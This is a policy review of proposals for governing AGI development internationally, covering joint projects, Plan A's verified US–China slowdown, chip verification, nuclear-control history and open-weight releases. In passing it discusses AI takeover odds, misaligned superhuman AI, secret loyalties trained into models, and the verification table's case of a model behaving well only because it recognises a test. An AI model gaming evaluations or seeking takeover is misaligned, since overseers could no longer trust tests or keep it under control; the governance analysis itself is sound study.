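A company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would build the AGI under contract, much as COMSAT's contractors built satellites, and the project would own the resulting models. To attract companies and gain a safe lead, the project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts in exchange for the ability to stop at dangerous moments. However, as with a merger of Western companies, the project would be more certain to speed up development early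 on than to pause it later.

MacAskill's security measures are meant both to prevent theft and to stop the United States from taking over the project. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founding states, so that at least six would have to agree to decrypt them.

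These protections are strongest before a model goes into use. To run it, the founders have to release the weights to a data centre. An American data centre would then have a usable copy, unless its chips could hide the weights from the operator. Brundage wrote in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that people generally considered this kind of chip security impractical for frontier AI. MacAskill also does not say how many governments must act to trigger a kill switch. If one is enough, a single government, or a hacker who breaks into its systems, could halt the project. Bostrom's proposal for a shared off switch avoids this by requiring several countries to act together.

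### Why would the United States join?

MacAskill lists several benefits for the United States, including shared costs, foreign talent and first claim on scarce chips. The financial benefit looks modest, and a secure supply of chips is probably worth more. MacAskill thinks the largest training run may cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The eight other founders would contribute about $150 billion to a project of that size, and the United States at least $520 billion.

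The allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI or build a rival project. Belfield doubts that the last threat is fully credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection. MacAskill replies that weak threats may be enough, since the United States would give up so little under his plan. He expects American leaders to be most receptive if they believe recursive self-improvement is about to begin, though that is also when a government might be most tempted to keep everything for itself.

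### What would non-members and China get?

A country would stay in good standing if it trained no model above the limit without permission and did not attack members. In return, it could buy access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products and receive part of the 10% of equity set aside for benefit sharing. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

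The shared income would be small unless AGI transformed the world economy. If the project made $1 trillion a year in profit, 10% of that would come to about $12 for each person on Earth. MacAskill thinks the profits from AGI could be far larger. They would have to be far larger before many governments would give up a serious AI programme for the money, though access to useful models might persuade them sooner.

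China could join as an ordinary member. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make this more likely, though Taiwan could join later as "Chinese Taipei". As a member, China could buy frontier chips that American export controls restrict. It might accept these terms if its leaders feared losing control of AI more than they feared American dominance.

But China would have to submit its largest training runs to a body in which its main rival has a majority. Even if it bought all 23% on sale, it would usually fall short of the one-third needed to block a major decision. It would also depend on the same American-led body to keep the promise to respect its sovereignty. China would lose trade if it refused to join, but it has its own chipmakers and strong AI companies, and many countries would be reluctant to give up Chinese products. China therefore seems more likely to stay outside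 and keep racing than to join an arrangement in which it has so little say.

### A world monopoly and an allied laboratory

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to do advanced AI research beyond a set level. A global moratorium would make larger training runs illegal everywhere else. Member states would require cloud-computing companies to block such runs and would monitor the hardware. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil add closed facilities, an isolated computer network and security clearances for staff. MAGIC would also distribute the benefits of safe AI globally.

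The moratorium would end the race, so MAGIC's researchers could spend years on a safety problem. States could agree to a moratorium without building a laboratory, but MAGIC would give them a place to continue the research and a reason to sign, because they would share in the results. If they couldn't enforce the moratorium, MAGIC would become one more competitor, with heavier security than the rest. MAGIC would also concentrate control more completely than any other design considered here.

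Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a joint laboratory and a separate monitoring agency. In his original plan, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), frontier training would move to one international facility. The agency would check how everyone else used their chips, and only countries that committed to safe practices could import large numbers of them. The laboratory would share its models under the agency's supervision. Each institution would help the other, because access to chips and models gives states a reason to accept inspection.

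Belfield later proposed a narrower version of the laboratory, as a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading Western companies. It would start with a pilot and grow with each generation of chips. If it succeeded, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, or even exclusively, and companies outside it would get them a generation later. Users could access the models through a central service, or licensed organisations in each country could hold copies under inspection, much as power stations receive uranium from an enrichment plant.

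Belfield ranks this partnership against private development and a national project on seven criteria. The partnership comes first on five, including safety and the risk of misuse, second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his judgements, and the first place on misuse depends on allies having real influence. Yet he expects the United States to make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies, who could complain or leave if they objected. MacAskill's proposal would give allies a veto over the most important decisions, which is a much better check if the treaty includes it and the United States honours it.

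### Too slow, too leaky or too threatening?

Joint projects are often slow. ITER, a fusion experiment whose members include the United States, China, Russia and the European Union, was originally due to produce its first plasma in 2016 and is now due to begin research in 2034. Belfield's model for an allied partnership, the F-35 fighter programme, is notorious for delays and cost overruns. A joint AGI project that fell behind private companies would lose the lead that was supposed to give it time for safety work.

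Intelsat shows that an international project can move quickly. Its founders took only two years to get from an American law to an international agreement, and another five to reach global coverage. They kept the first group small, postponed the hardest disputes and let one company manage the work. MacAskill's proposal copies these features and leaves daily decisions to the United States. But two years of negotiation is a long time when the leading companies are only months apart, and the features that would make the project fast would also reduce the allies' control over it.

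More partners also mean more people who could leak secrets. Klaus Fuchs, who spied on the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. To reduce this risk, Belfield would keep the data centres in the United States, protected by American security agencies. He notes that the country already shares very sensitive intelligence with its closest allies. The data centres MacAskill proposes in other countries would give those allies a better check on Washington, but would also create more places to defend. Brundage would have the partners build highly secure chips and data centres before they pool their knowledge of how to make AI more capable, which is sensible but adds to the delay.

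Countries outside an allied project may see it as a hostile bloc. Belfield responds that it would be hard for a joint project to prepare a surprise attack, because too many governments and companies would have to know. The project would also produce records of its training runs and safety tests, and could show edited versions to China. This might calm fears of a sudden strike, but it would do less to ease the fear of permanent inferiority, since Belfield's plan would continue to deny China the best chips.

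A new European laboratory could add a competitor without giving Europe any influence over the leading companies. It might still give European governments technical staff who can judge the companies' claims, and MacAskill suggests that a credible rival programme could help allies negotiate a share in an American one. EFAI is too small to be much of a threat in such negotiations. The Dutch government's power to restrict exports of ASML's machines probably gives Europe more leverage over an American AGI project than the new laboratory will.

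## Could rival states keep AI development slow and visible to each other?

Rival governments could restrain each other without owning a project together by keeping their own AI companies, agreeing on how fast to go and letting the other side check. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is the fullest proposal of this kind. It recommends a deal called Plan A, under which the United States and China would make AI research public, let dozens of companies reach the frontier, delay superintelligence until 2040 and give each side the means to destroy the other's newest data centres.

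### The case against building AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six and a former OpenAI researcher, set out much of the reasoning in the AI Futures Project's 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that the public typically learned of a new frontier capability three to nine months after a company first had it. He expected this delay to grow with AGI, because a company whose AI does the research needs to tell fewer people, and its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and an order to stop.

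A few dozen people would then have to find out whether the newest systems were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to act on. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was misaligned superhuman AI that the people in charge believed was safe. If the AI worked as intended, the same small group could use it to take over the government.

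Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race. He changed his mind partly because he came to think rivals were already racing about as hard as they could. He also concluded that secrecy hides a project from the wrong people, since the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. And he no longer trusted well-meaning developers not to abuse so much power.

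He still did not want companies to publish their models' weights, because terrorists could then use the models too. Companies would publish what their internal models can do and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the models are not endangering the public. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model in use inside a company. They could search for signs of misalignment, and the company could cut off anyone who misused the access. Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

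The weakest step in this argument is the claim that rivals are already developing AI as fast as they can. If China is not yet racing to superintelligence, news of an American breakthrough might persuade it to start. Disclosure alone also leaves the decisions with the same few people, as Kokotajlo acknowledged. Plan A tries to solve both problems by combining disclosure with an agreement on pace.

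### What Plan A would require

In the scenario, an American president proposes the deal in 2029 and China accepts. According to the summary in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), chip factories and the owners of large data centres declare their purchases and sales, and each country's inspectors visit the other's sites. All new training stops, though companies can keep running existing models for customers. Most other countries join by the end of the year.

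Research resumes in 2030 at a pace slow enough for safety work to keep up. In 2035, when AI at least matches top human experts in every field, the parties pause again and use these systems to study alignment. They resume a careful advance to superintelligence in 2040. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo explains that each country regulates its own companies and can see what the others are doing, without a global regulator.

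Companies would publish almost everything about how they train models and what happens on their research computers, but keep conversations with customers private. This helps enforcement because competitors and outside auditors could recognise a dangerous experiment and would have a motive to report it. It also spreads power, because the agreement slows frontier development and companies everywhere could copy the leaders' methods and catch up. Outsiders could also see which values a company trains into its AI, which Kokotajlo compares to reading the ingredient label on food. That makes it harder to hide a secret loyalty of the kind that Davidson and colleagues describe.

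Plan A's openness would be reckless without the limit on pace. The plan deliberately brings many companies close together, and a race in the Armstrong model is usually least safe when many teams are close.

Publishing research might also speed up the search for better algorithms. In the online discussion after the launch of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic feared that researchers would find a way to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that controlling data centres would then achieve little. The critic wanted to restrict advanced research to people with security clearances and to place Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant objected that both governments would then know the method and could use it secretly. Defenders of *AI 2040* added that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

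Plan A calls for progress to come from larger data centres instead of better algorithms, because a government can shut down a data centre but cannot withdraw an algorithm once people know it. This is hard to combine with publication, because regulators would have to hold back research on algorithms that thousands of newly informed people could pursue on small computers.

Larger data centres would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows from the equivalent of about 280 million Nvidia H100 chips around 2029 to 60 billion in 2034, so a race that restarted in 2034 would have some 200 times as much computing power as the old one.

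The two countries therefore build their new data centres where the rival can easily reach them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy them to keep them out of American hands. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. The paper calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Both sides would lose the data centres they had built since the agreement, but the attacks would target machines rather than cities.

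This is a strong deterrent to cheating, but a false alarm would do enormous damage. By 2035 in the scenario, AI and robots do about 85% of all work by value, so a government that destroyed its own data centres because it misread a rival's intentions would wreck its economy.

Plan A also spreads access to AI more evenly than it spreads income. Fees for computing power and robots fund a dividend for each American adult of $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. People elsewhere get an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, which the authors call "a concession to political reality".

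### How the authors rank the alternatives

Plan A recommends a deal that its writers do not expect to happen. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, explains that the American government makes wise choices in the story because the writers decided it would, while other countries had to behave believably. The consequences of the deal are predictions, including 50% economic growth in 2032, which James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute dismissed as close to "science fantasy". He may well be right, but inspectors could count chips even if the economy grew more slowly.

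Eli Lifland, another co-author, estimated how each plan would turn out if someone attempted it starting in early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
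| B: sabotage China's programme and spend the lead on safety | About 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: halt frontier progress for at least a few years | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

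Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. The authors disagree widely about the danger of a race. Under Plan D, Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of avoiding takeover and Ryan Greenblatt gives 55%. The authors are ranking their own proposal, so these judgements are better evidence of how they think than of what would happen.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, still consider it very dangerous. Lifland estimates that under the plan there is a 28% chance of AI takeover and a 30% chance of a future without takeover that still falls well short of great. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the plan amounts to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", though he thinks every alternative is worse.

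The closest competitor to Plan A is Plan S. The Plan A proposal says Plan S might be better, partly because a simple halt is harder for regulators to get wrong. It still argues for Plan A on the grounds that any deal will probably break down eventually, and that by then Plan A will have produced more safety research, since researchers will have had more capable systems to study and use.

Lifland puts the chance that a slowdown deal dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years at roughly 35 to 40%. If the risk stayed the same for another five years, the deal would more likely than not fail before 2040. This supports using the time productively, but the deal might also fail just as the parties had trained AI close to the dangerous level. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard, or trusts regulators less, has good reason to prefer the halt.

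More broadly, Séb Krier, who comments on AI policy, argues that a scenario makes a plan look more coherent than it is, and that this one gives too little attention to Taiwan and to how governments might abuse their new powers. The authors reply that they do not propose nationalising companies, and that transparency would let the public see how governments use the powers they already have.

### What inspectors could check

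Most verification schemes start with chips, because other parts of AI development leave fewer physical traces. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that frontier training needs huge amounts of computing power, and that large clusters of chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Few factories can make the chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory to the data centre.

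| What a rival wants to know | How inspectors could find out | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Sales records, factory audits, satellite images and visits | Smuggled chips and old ones with no records |
| Is a known data centre training a new model? | Devices that allow it only to run approved models | Tampering, or training disguised as ordinary use |
| Did a company train a model as it declared? | Rerunning samples of the recorded work | Work done at another, undeclared site |
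| Has anyone found a much more efficient method? | Published research, interviews and whistleblowers | An idea that a small team keeps to itself |
| Is the new model safe? | Tests, and study of how the company trained it | A model that behaves well only because it recognises the test |

Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects investigators to find 98.5% of existing chips. In the main scenario, about 1% of chip sales are untraceable at first, and analysts later find half of these chips in data centres identified from satellite images. The remaining 0.5% would amount to 1.4 million H100-equivalents. If a government gathered these in one place and ran them at 40% of their top speed, they could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, or 17 times the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty.

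A hidden project could train a very large model. Alexander reports a calculation that a country hiding 1.5% of its computing power would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But the country could read everyone else's published research and add its own secret discoveries, and better algorithms could also shorten the time it needed.

Scattered computers are a smaller loophole as long as frontier training needs huge data centres. Alexander warns that if university-grade hardware became enough to train a dangerous AI, anyone could hide a few machines, and countries that do not trust each other could no longer make a deal.

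Inspectors could deter cheating at known data centres by rerunning some of the declared work. Equipment on a data centre's network would record what went in and out, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen pieces on chips they trust. If a data centre replaced 1% of its declared work with secret training, inspectors who reran 300 pieces would have a 95% chance of catching at least one false record (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), assuming every check was reliable. They would not need to read all of the company's data, which matters to governments that fear espionage.

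The necessary equipment is at an early stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot of such a system on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo builds this hardware, so it has an interest in the idea succeeding. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, makes pessimistic assumptions and still finds that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, which is little compared with what companies spend on data centres.

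Delay would make chips harder to track. Marsh points out in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that the number of chips keeps growing, and that China is building its own supply chain, which will leave investigators with fewer foreign sales records to consult. Marsh wants the United States to start a register of chips now. He also wants it to develop equipment that can quickly restrict a data centre to running approved models, because companies would fight any deal that required them to unplug their machines.

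### An inspectorate, a ban or a threat of sabotage

Plan A relies on states watching each other. OpenAI's leaders and Belfield have proposed a monitoring agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose international inspectors would do much of this work. Countries without strong intelligence services would then get reliable information too, and a rival might accept a neutral inspector more readily than an American or Chinese one. But the agency would only check compliance, so its value would depend on the limits that states agree to and how they respond when it reports a violation.

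*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban that would last until AI development can proceed safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track chips and prohibit dangerous research, but people could keep using today's AI. A fixed limit is easier to enforce than a rule that requires inspectors to judge whether each new system is safe. The research ban would make the agreement more intrusive than Plan A, since it would cover ideas as well as machines, but it would also address the danger of efficient algorithms more directly.

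Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that deterrence could work without a treaty. If one state tries to use superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals are in danger whether it succeeds or loses control of its AI, so they have reason to sabotage the project, first by covertly spoiling training runs and, if necessary, by physically attacking data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and believe that something like it is already emerging. Plan B, by contrast, uses sabotage to help one side stay ahead.

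The analogy with nuclear weapons is weak in one important respect, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, while a saboteur has to act before superintelligence exists, based on an estimate of how close a rival is. The saboteur may start a war over a harmless project if it acts too early, or lose its only chance to stop the rival if it waits too long. Rendall and colleagues also warn that secret cyberattacks could leave one side unaware that its forces were already compromised, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win.

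Sabotage would be a safer deterrent if each side could see the other's research, because neither would have to guess how far the other had got. Plan A keeps the threat of sabotage but adds inspection and puts its targets in agreed places. States could also use the threat to enforce a ban. Sabotage alone can stop a project, but it doesn't help states decide when AI development may safely continue.

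### Why nuclear control failed in 1946 and later succeeded

The United States tried to put atomic energy under international control while it was the only country with the bomb. In March 1946 the State Department published a plan written largely by a panel that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The panel doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear programmes, because the same materials and plants can be used to generate power or make bombs. It proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous facilities.

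Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country be able to veto the punishment.

The Soviet Union wanted every country to ban the bomb and destroy its stocks before anyone set up controls, and it refused to give up its veto. The order of these steps was a central obstacle. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union opened its territory to inspectors and gave up its bomb project. Soviet leaders also expected America's allies to dominate the new authority. Stalin was already building a bomb, and the Americans tested two of theirs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the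 Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Later inspection schemes succeeded because they required less of states. The IAEA, founded in 1957, grew out of President Eisenhower's offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries kept their bombs and promised to work towards disarmament. The other members accepted inspection in return for access to civilian technology. By then both superpowers had arsenals that could survive a first strike, so neither had to give up its security, and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Spy satellites also let them count each other's missile launchers, which made the arms limits of 1972 possible without inspectors on the ground.

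The IAEA's record is mixed. Inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, so the agency sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites. In 1992 its measurements contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium, but the agency relied on other governments to act, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Alexander adds that the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

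Plan A avoids Baruch's worst mistake, because both countries would stop training and admit inspectors in the same year. The country that is behind would also gain, since it could catch up using published research, but that makes the leader harder to persuade. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the leading powers keep their advantage, whereas under Plan A the United States would give up most of its own.

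Kokotajlo argues that the United States has more reason to accept restraint than it had with nuclear weapons. Superintelligence might turn on its owners or help a president become a dictator at home, while bombs are very unlikely to do either. This is a good reason for a deal if American leaders believe it. But the panel of 1946 would probably have been sceptical about the inspections, because AI chips, like nuclear materials, have both harmless and dangerous uses. Plan A depends on monitoring equipment to tell these uses apart without international ownership.

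### Where diplomacy stands

*Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports that AI was a main topic at the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

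Three days after Trump's speech, the White House announced an agreement with China. The two countries will hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American one refers to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese one uses "AI". According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two countries will also speed up work on communication in military crises.

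The incident channel could help officials in a crisis like RAND's Robot Insurgency, where they need to find out quickly whether China is behind an attack. But the agreement does not limit training, require either country to declare its chips, or provide for inspections. China described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026), which does not commit it to slowing down.

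China has less computing power than the United States and its allies, and its chips are of lower quality. An agreement that keeps the two sides level might therefore appeal more to China than to the United States. The gap in computing power also makes it harder for China to hide a project large enough to compete.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, cautiously supports Rendall and colleagues' view that China is not yet racing to superintelligence. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be.

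Some evidence also suggests that China is racing. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as his company's ultimate goal in September 2025, and other Chinese companies are competing to build the most advanced models. China's more modest effort may reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of ambition, and the two would be hard to tell apart.

On balance, the evidence supports Rendall and colleagues about the Chinese government's present priorities, but it is little help in predicting what China would do with more chips or after an American breakthrough. The United States can influence both. CNAS recommends that it set up diplomatic channels with China on AI, but also that it prepare to steal AGI technology if China develops it first and rehearse ways of stopping a Chinese project. Such preparations might be prudent, but if China learned of them, it would have more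 reason to race.

The AI Futures Project has since reconsidered where Plan A should start. Its August 2026 paper *How to pace the US frontier* suggests regulating American companies first and then seeking an international agreement. Slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from or steal. The United States could do this without waiting for a treaty, but only for as long as it kept its lead. Marsh suggests an equally modest first deal with China, in which the two countries would disclose their AI progress and inspect each other's large data centres without limiting either. This would let both countries test the inspections before their security depended on them.

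## Does open release spread control or speed up the race?

Plan A would make AI research public only under an agreement that limits the pace of development. Some developers already publish their methods, and even their models' weights, without one. This gives more people access to AI, but it can also help rivals catch up with the leader.

### When everyone has the same code

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) expected AI to advance only modestly faster if developers promptly released all their source code and published their scientific ideas. He thought this openness would do more to narrow the gap between competitors. Developers who use the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them would be near the frontier in the last stage of a race.

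When several developers are close to the frontier, it is harder for one of them to monopolise advanced AI. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI in 2015. But close competition also leaves the leader less time for safety. This matters most if developers can build some safeguards only after finishing the rest of the system. A small lead would also be a problem if a safe system ran more slowly than an unsafe one.

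Free code may also favour people who are already powerful. Once everyone has the algorithms, computing power matters more, and money can buy it. The opposite could happen if computers are plentiful and only ideas are missing. Suppose a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each key idea in the time available, and a team of ten has a 65% chance. If AGI needs three such ideas and everyone works in secret, the team is about 275 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If two of the three ideas are public, it is only 6.5 times as likely. Openness could therefore let a very small group win the race, which Musk did not intend.

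Bostrom's conclusions differ for each kind of openness.

| What developers disclose | Effect on the race | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scientific ideas | Narrows the leader's margin | Makes monopoly less likely and nationalisation harder |
| Safety methods and known risks | Helps every developer take precautions | Little direct effect |
| Capabilities and expected progress | May intensify it, as in the Armstrong model | Helps society prepare and shows governments when to step in |
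| Goals and governance | Eases it, if rivals would gain from each other's success | Helps projects with widely shared goals |

Openness about safety methods is the only kind that seems "unambiguously good" to Bostrom, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. But safety research can be hard to separate from capability research. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and also made chatbots much better products. Giving outsiders access to the systems also has a safety benefit. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, which they test all the time, so outside critics may help safety research more than capability research.

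Bostrom also considers starting open and closing later, when a close race becomes dangerous. OpenAI did roughly this. It released its first language model freely in 2018, released GPT-2 in stages and withheld the weights of GPT-3. But openness is not a credible promise to share the benefits of AGI if the developer can stop sharing whenever it likes.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A developer that publishes its discoveries gets no promise from its rivals in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up a dangerous line of research.

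In each round of the model, two states decide whether to fund research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. Each new discovery at the frontier has a small chance of leading to transformative AI, which benefits the state that makes it and hurts the other. Under the pact, only the leader does research, and it shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between the two states stays the same. If either state breaks the terms, both race from then on.

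A pact in which the leader shares its technology and the laggard stops racing needs no outside authority to enforce it. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to go on sharing. The leader is sure to finish first and avoids the accidents that the laggard's research would cause, while the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Offering cash instead of shared technology can fail, because a leader that shares nothing keeps pulling ahead until the laggard is no longer a threat, and then it can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this has no reason to accept the money.

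Whether the pact works depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one numerical example, it works only if the lead is exactly two discoveries. With a lead of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. With a lead of three or more, the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when ordinary AI advances are so valuable that the laggard would keep racing however far behind it fell. When those advances are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up the race, with or without a pact.

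The Goldilocks effect also requires high stakes. If the penalty for losing in the same example falls from 4 to 1 per round, the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything, whatever the gap. A smaller penalty reduces the danger in the Armstrong model, but here it can cause the pact to fail.

Stafford and Trager find that the pact can hold despite some secrecy. If the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research, the laggard may still comply when accidents would do serious harm or the breakthrough is far away. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one on a fixed schedule. They tested these problems separately, so they did not show that the pact works when neither side can see the other's work.

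Their historical case is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet draft did not promise civilian technology, and the two governments added that promise after states without nuclear weapons objected. The record is mixed. States that received civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons, but joining the treaty made them less likely to start a weapons programme.

A similar deal between the United States and China looks unlikely at present. China would have to let the United States reach AGI first, even though Chinese companies are only months behind. The leader could also offer its older discoveries as a reward for restraint, but these are worth little if anyone can download a model nearly as good as the leader's.

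### How far behind are open-weight models?

On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago closed models had reached the scores of the newest open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its capabilities index, compared with its earlier estimate of three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks the models can complete.

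The lag may be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably a better guide to how well it handles unfamiliar work.

If open-weight developers are three months behind the leading company and keep their present pace, they would pass it halfway through a six-month pause in its development. Closed rivals would probably pass it sooner, so open-weight models are not yet the main obstacle to one company stopping alone. They would become a much bigger obstacle if all the closed developers agreed to stop together, because the best open-weight models come from companies outside the agreement. A joint pause might also slow those companies,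 to the extent that they learn from closed models.

Companies have commercial reasons to publish weights, but those reasons can disappear. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), one company makes a general model and another adapts it for a particular use. By opening its model, the first company gives up fees but gains reputation, attracts others to improve the model and no longer has to pay for running it. This suits the maker of a weak model, which could not charge much anyway. As the model gets better, opening it means giving up more in fees, so the company usually prefers to close it. Google follows this pattern, publishing weaker models and keeping its best ones closed. A follower that overtook the closed companies would have the same incentive to close its models, so open-weight models are an unreliable check on the leading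 company.

### Who dominates the downloads?

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day. Their main comparisons include only downloads within a year of a model's creation, because old software often fetches models that nobody uses.

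Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60% of downloads. Their share then fell steeply, first because hobbyists and online communities began adapting image generators, and later because Chinese companies released strong language models. Among models created in the last year of the data, those from China had 17.1% of downloads, those from American developers 15.8%, those from unaffiliated users 33.8%, and those from international or online groups 23.8%.

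These download shares make model development look less concentrated than it is, because they are based on who uploaded each file, not who developed the model. Three groups that mainly compress or repackage other developers' models had more than 22% of recent downloads. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together had 14%. Concentration started to rise again in 2025. Downloads are also a rough measure of use, since a company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it.

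*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) estimates how US government bond yields moved around 23 open-weight and 24 closed AI releases from late 2022 to 2025. It measures the change from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, adjusting for releases that came close together. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the rise around open releases is borderline (p = 0.04 to 0.08). Neither the models' performance nor their distance from the frontier explained the difference.

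Investors might expect open models to let more companies invest in AI, which would increase the demand for credit. They might also expect faster growth or greater danger, and the releases might have coincided with unrelated news. Share prices would indicate more directly whether open releases threaten the leading companies' profits, but Björkegren's results for shares are too imprecise to tell. The study is therefore good evidence that markets moved differently around the two kinds of release, but it does little to show that open weights spread economic power.

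### Three markets

Open weights can spread power in the market for AI applications without spreading it in the markets for models and computing power. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) treats an open release as a relationship between a model's developer and the companies that build on the model. Those companies may learn enough to catch up with the developer, or they may become dependent on it.

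The clearest gains are in applications. A hospital or a start-up can adapt an open-weight model without permission. Two studies cited by Björkegren found such models 70 to 90% cheaper to use than closed ones of similar ability. Mozilla's examples include speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a program that diagnoses cassava disease on a phone with no signal.

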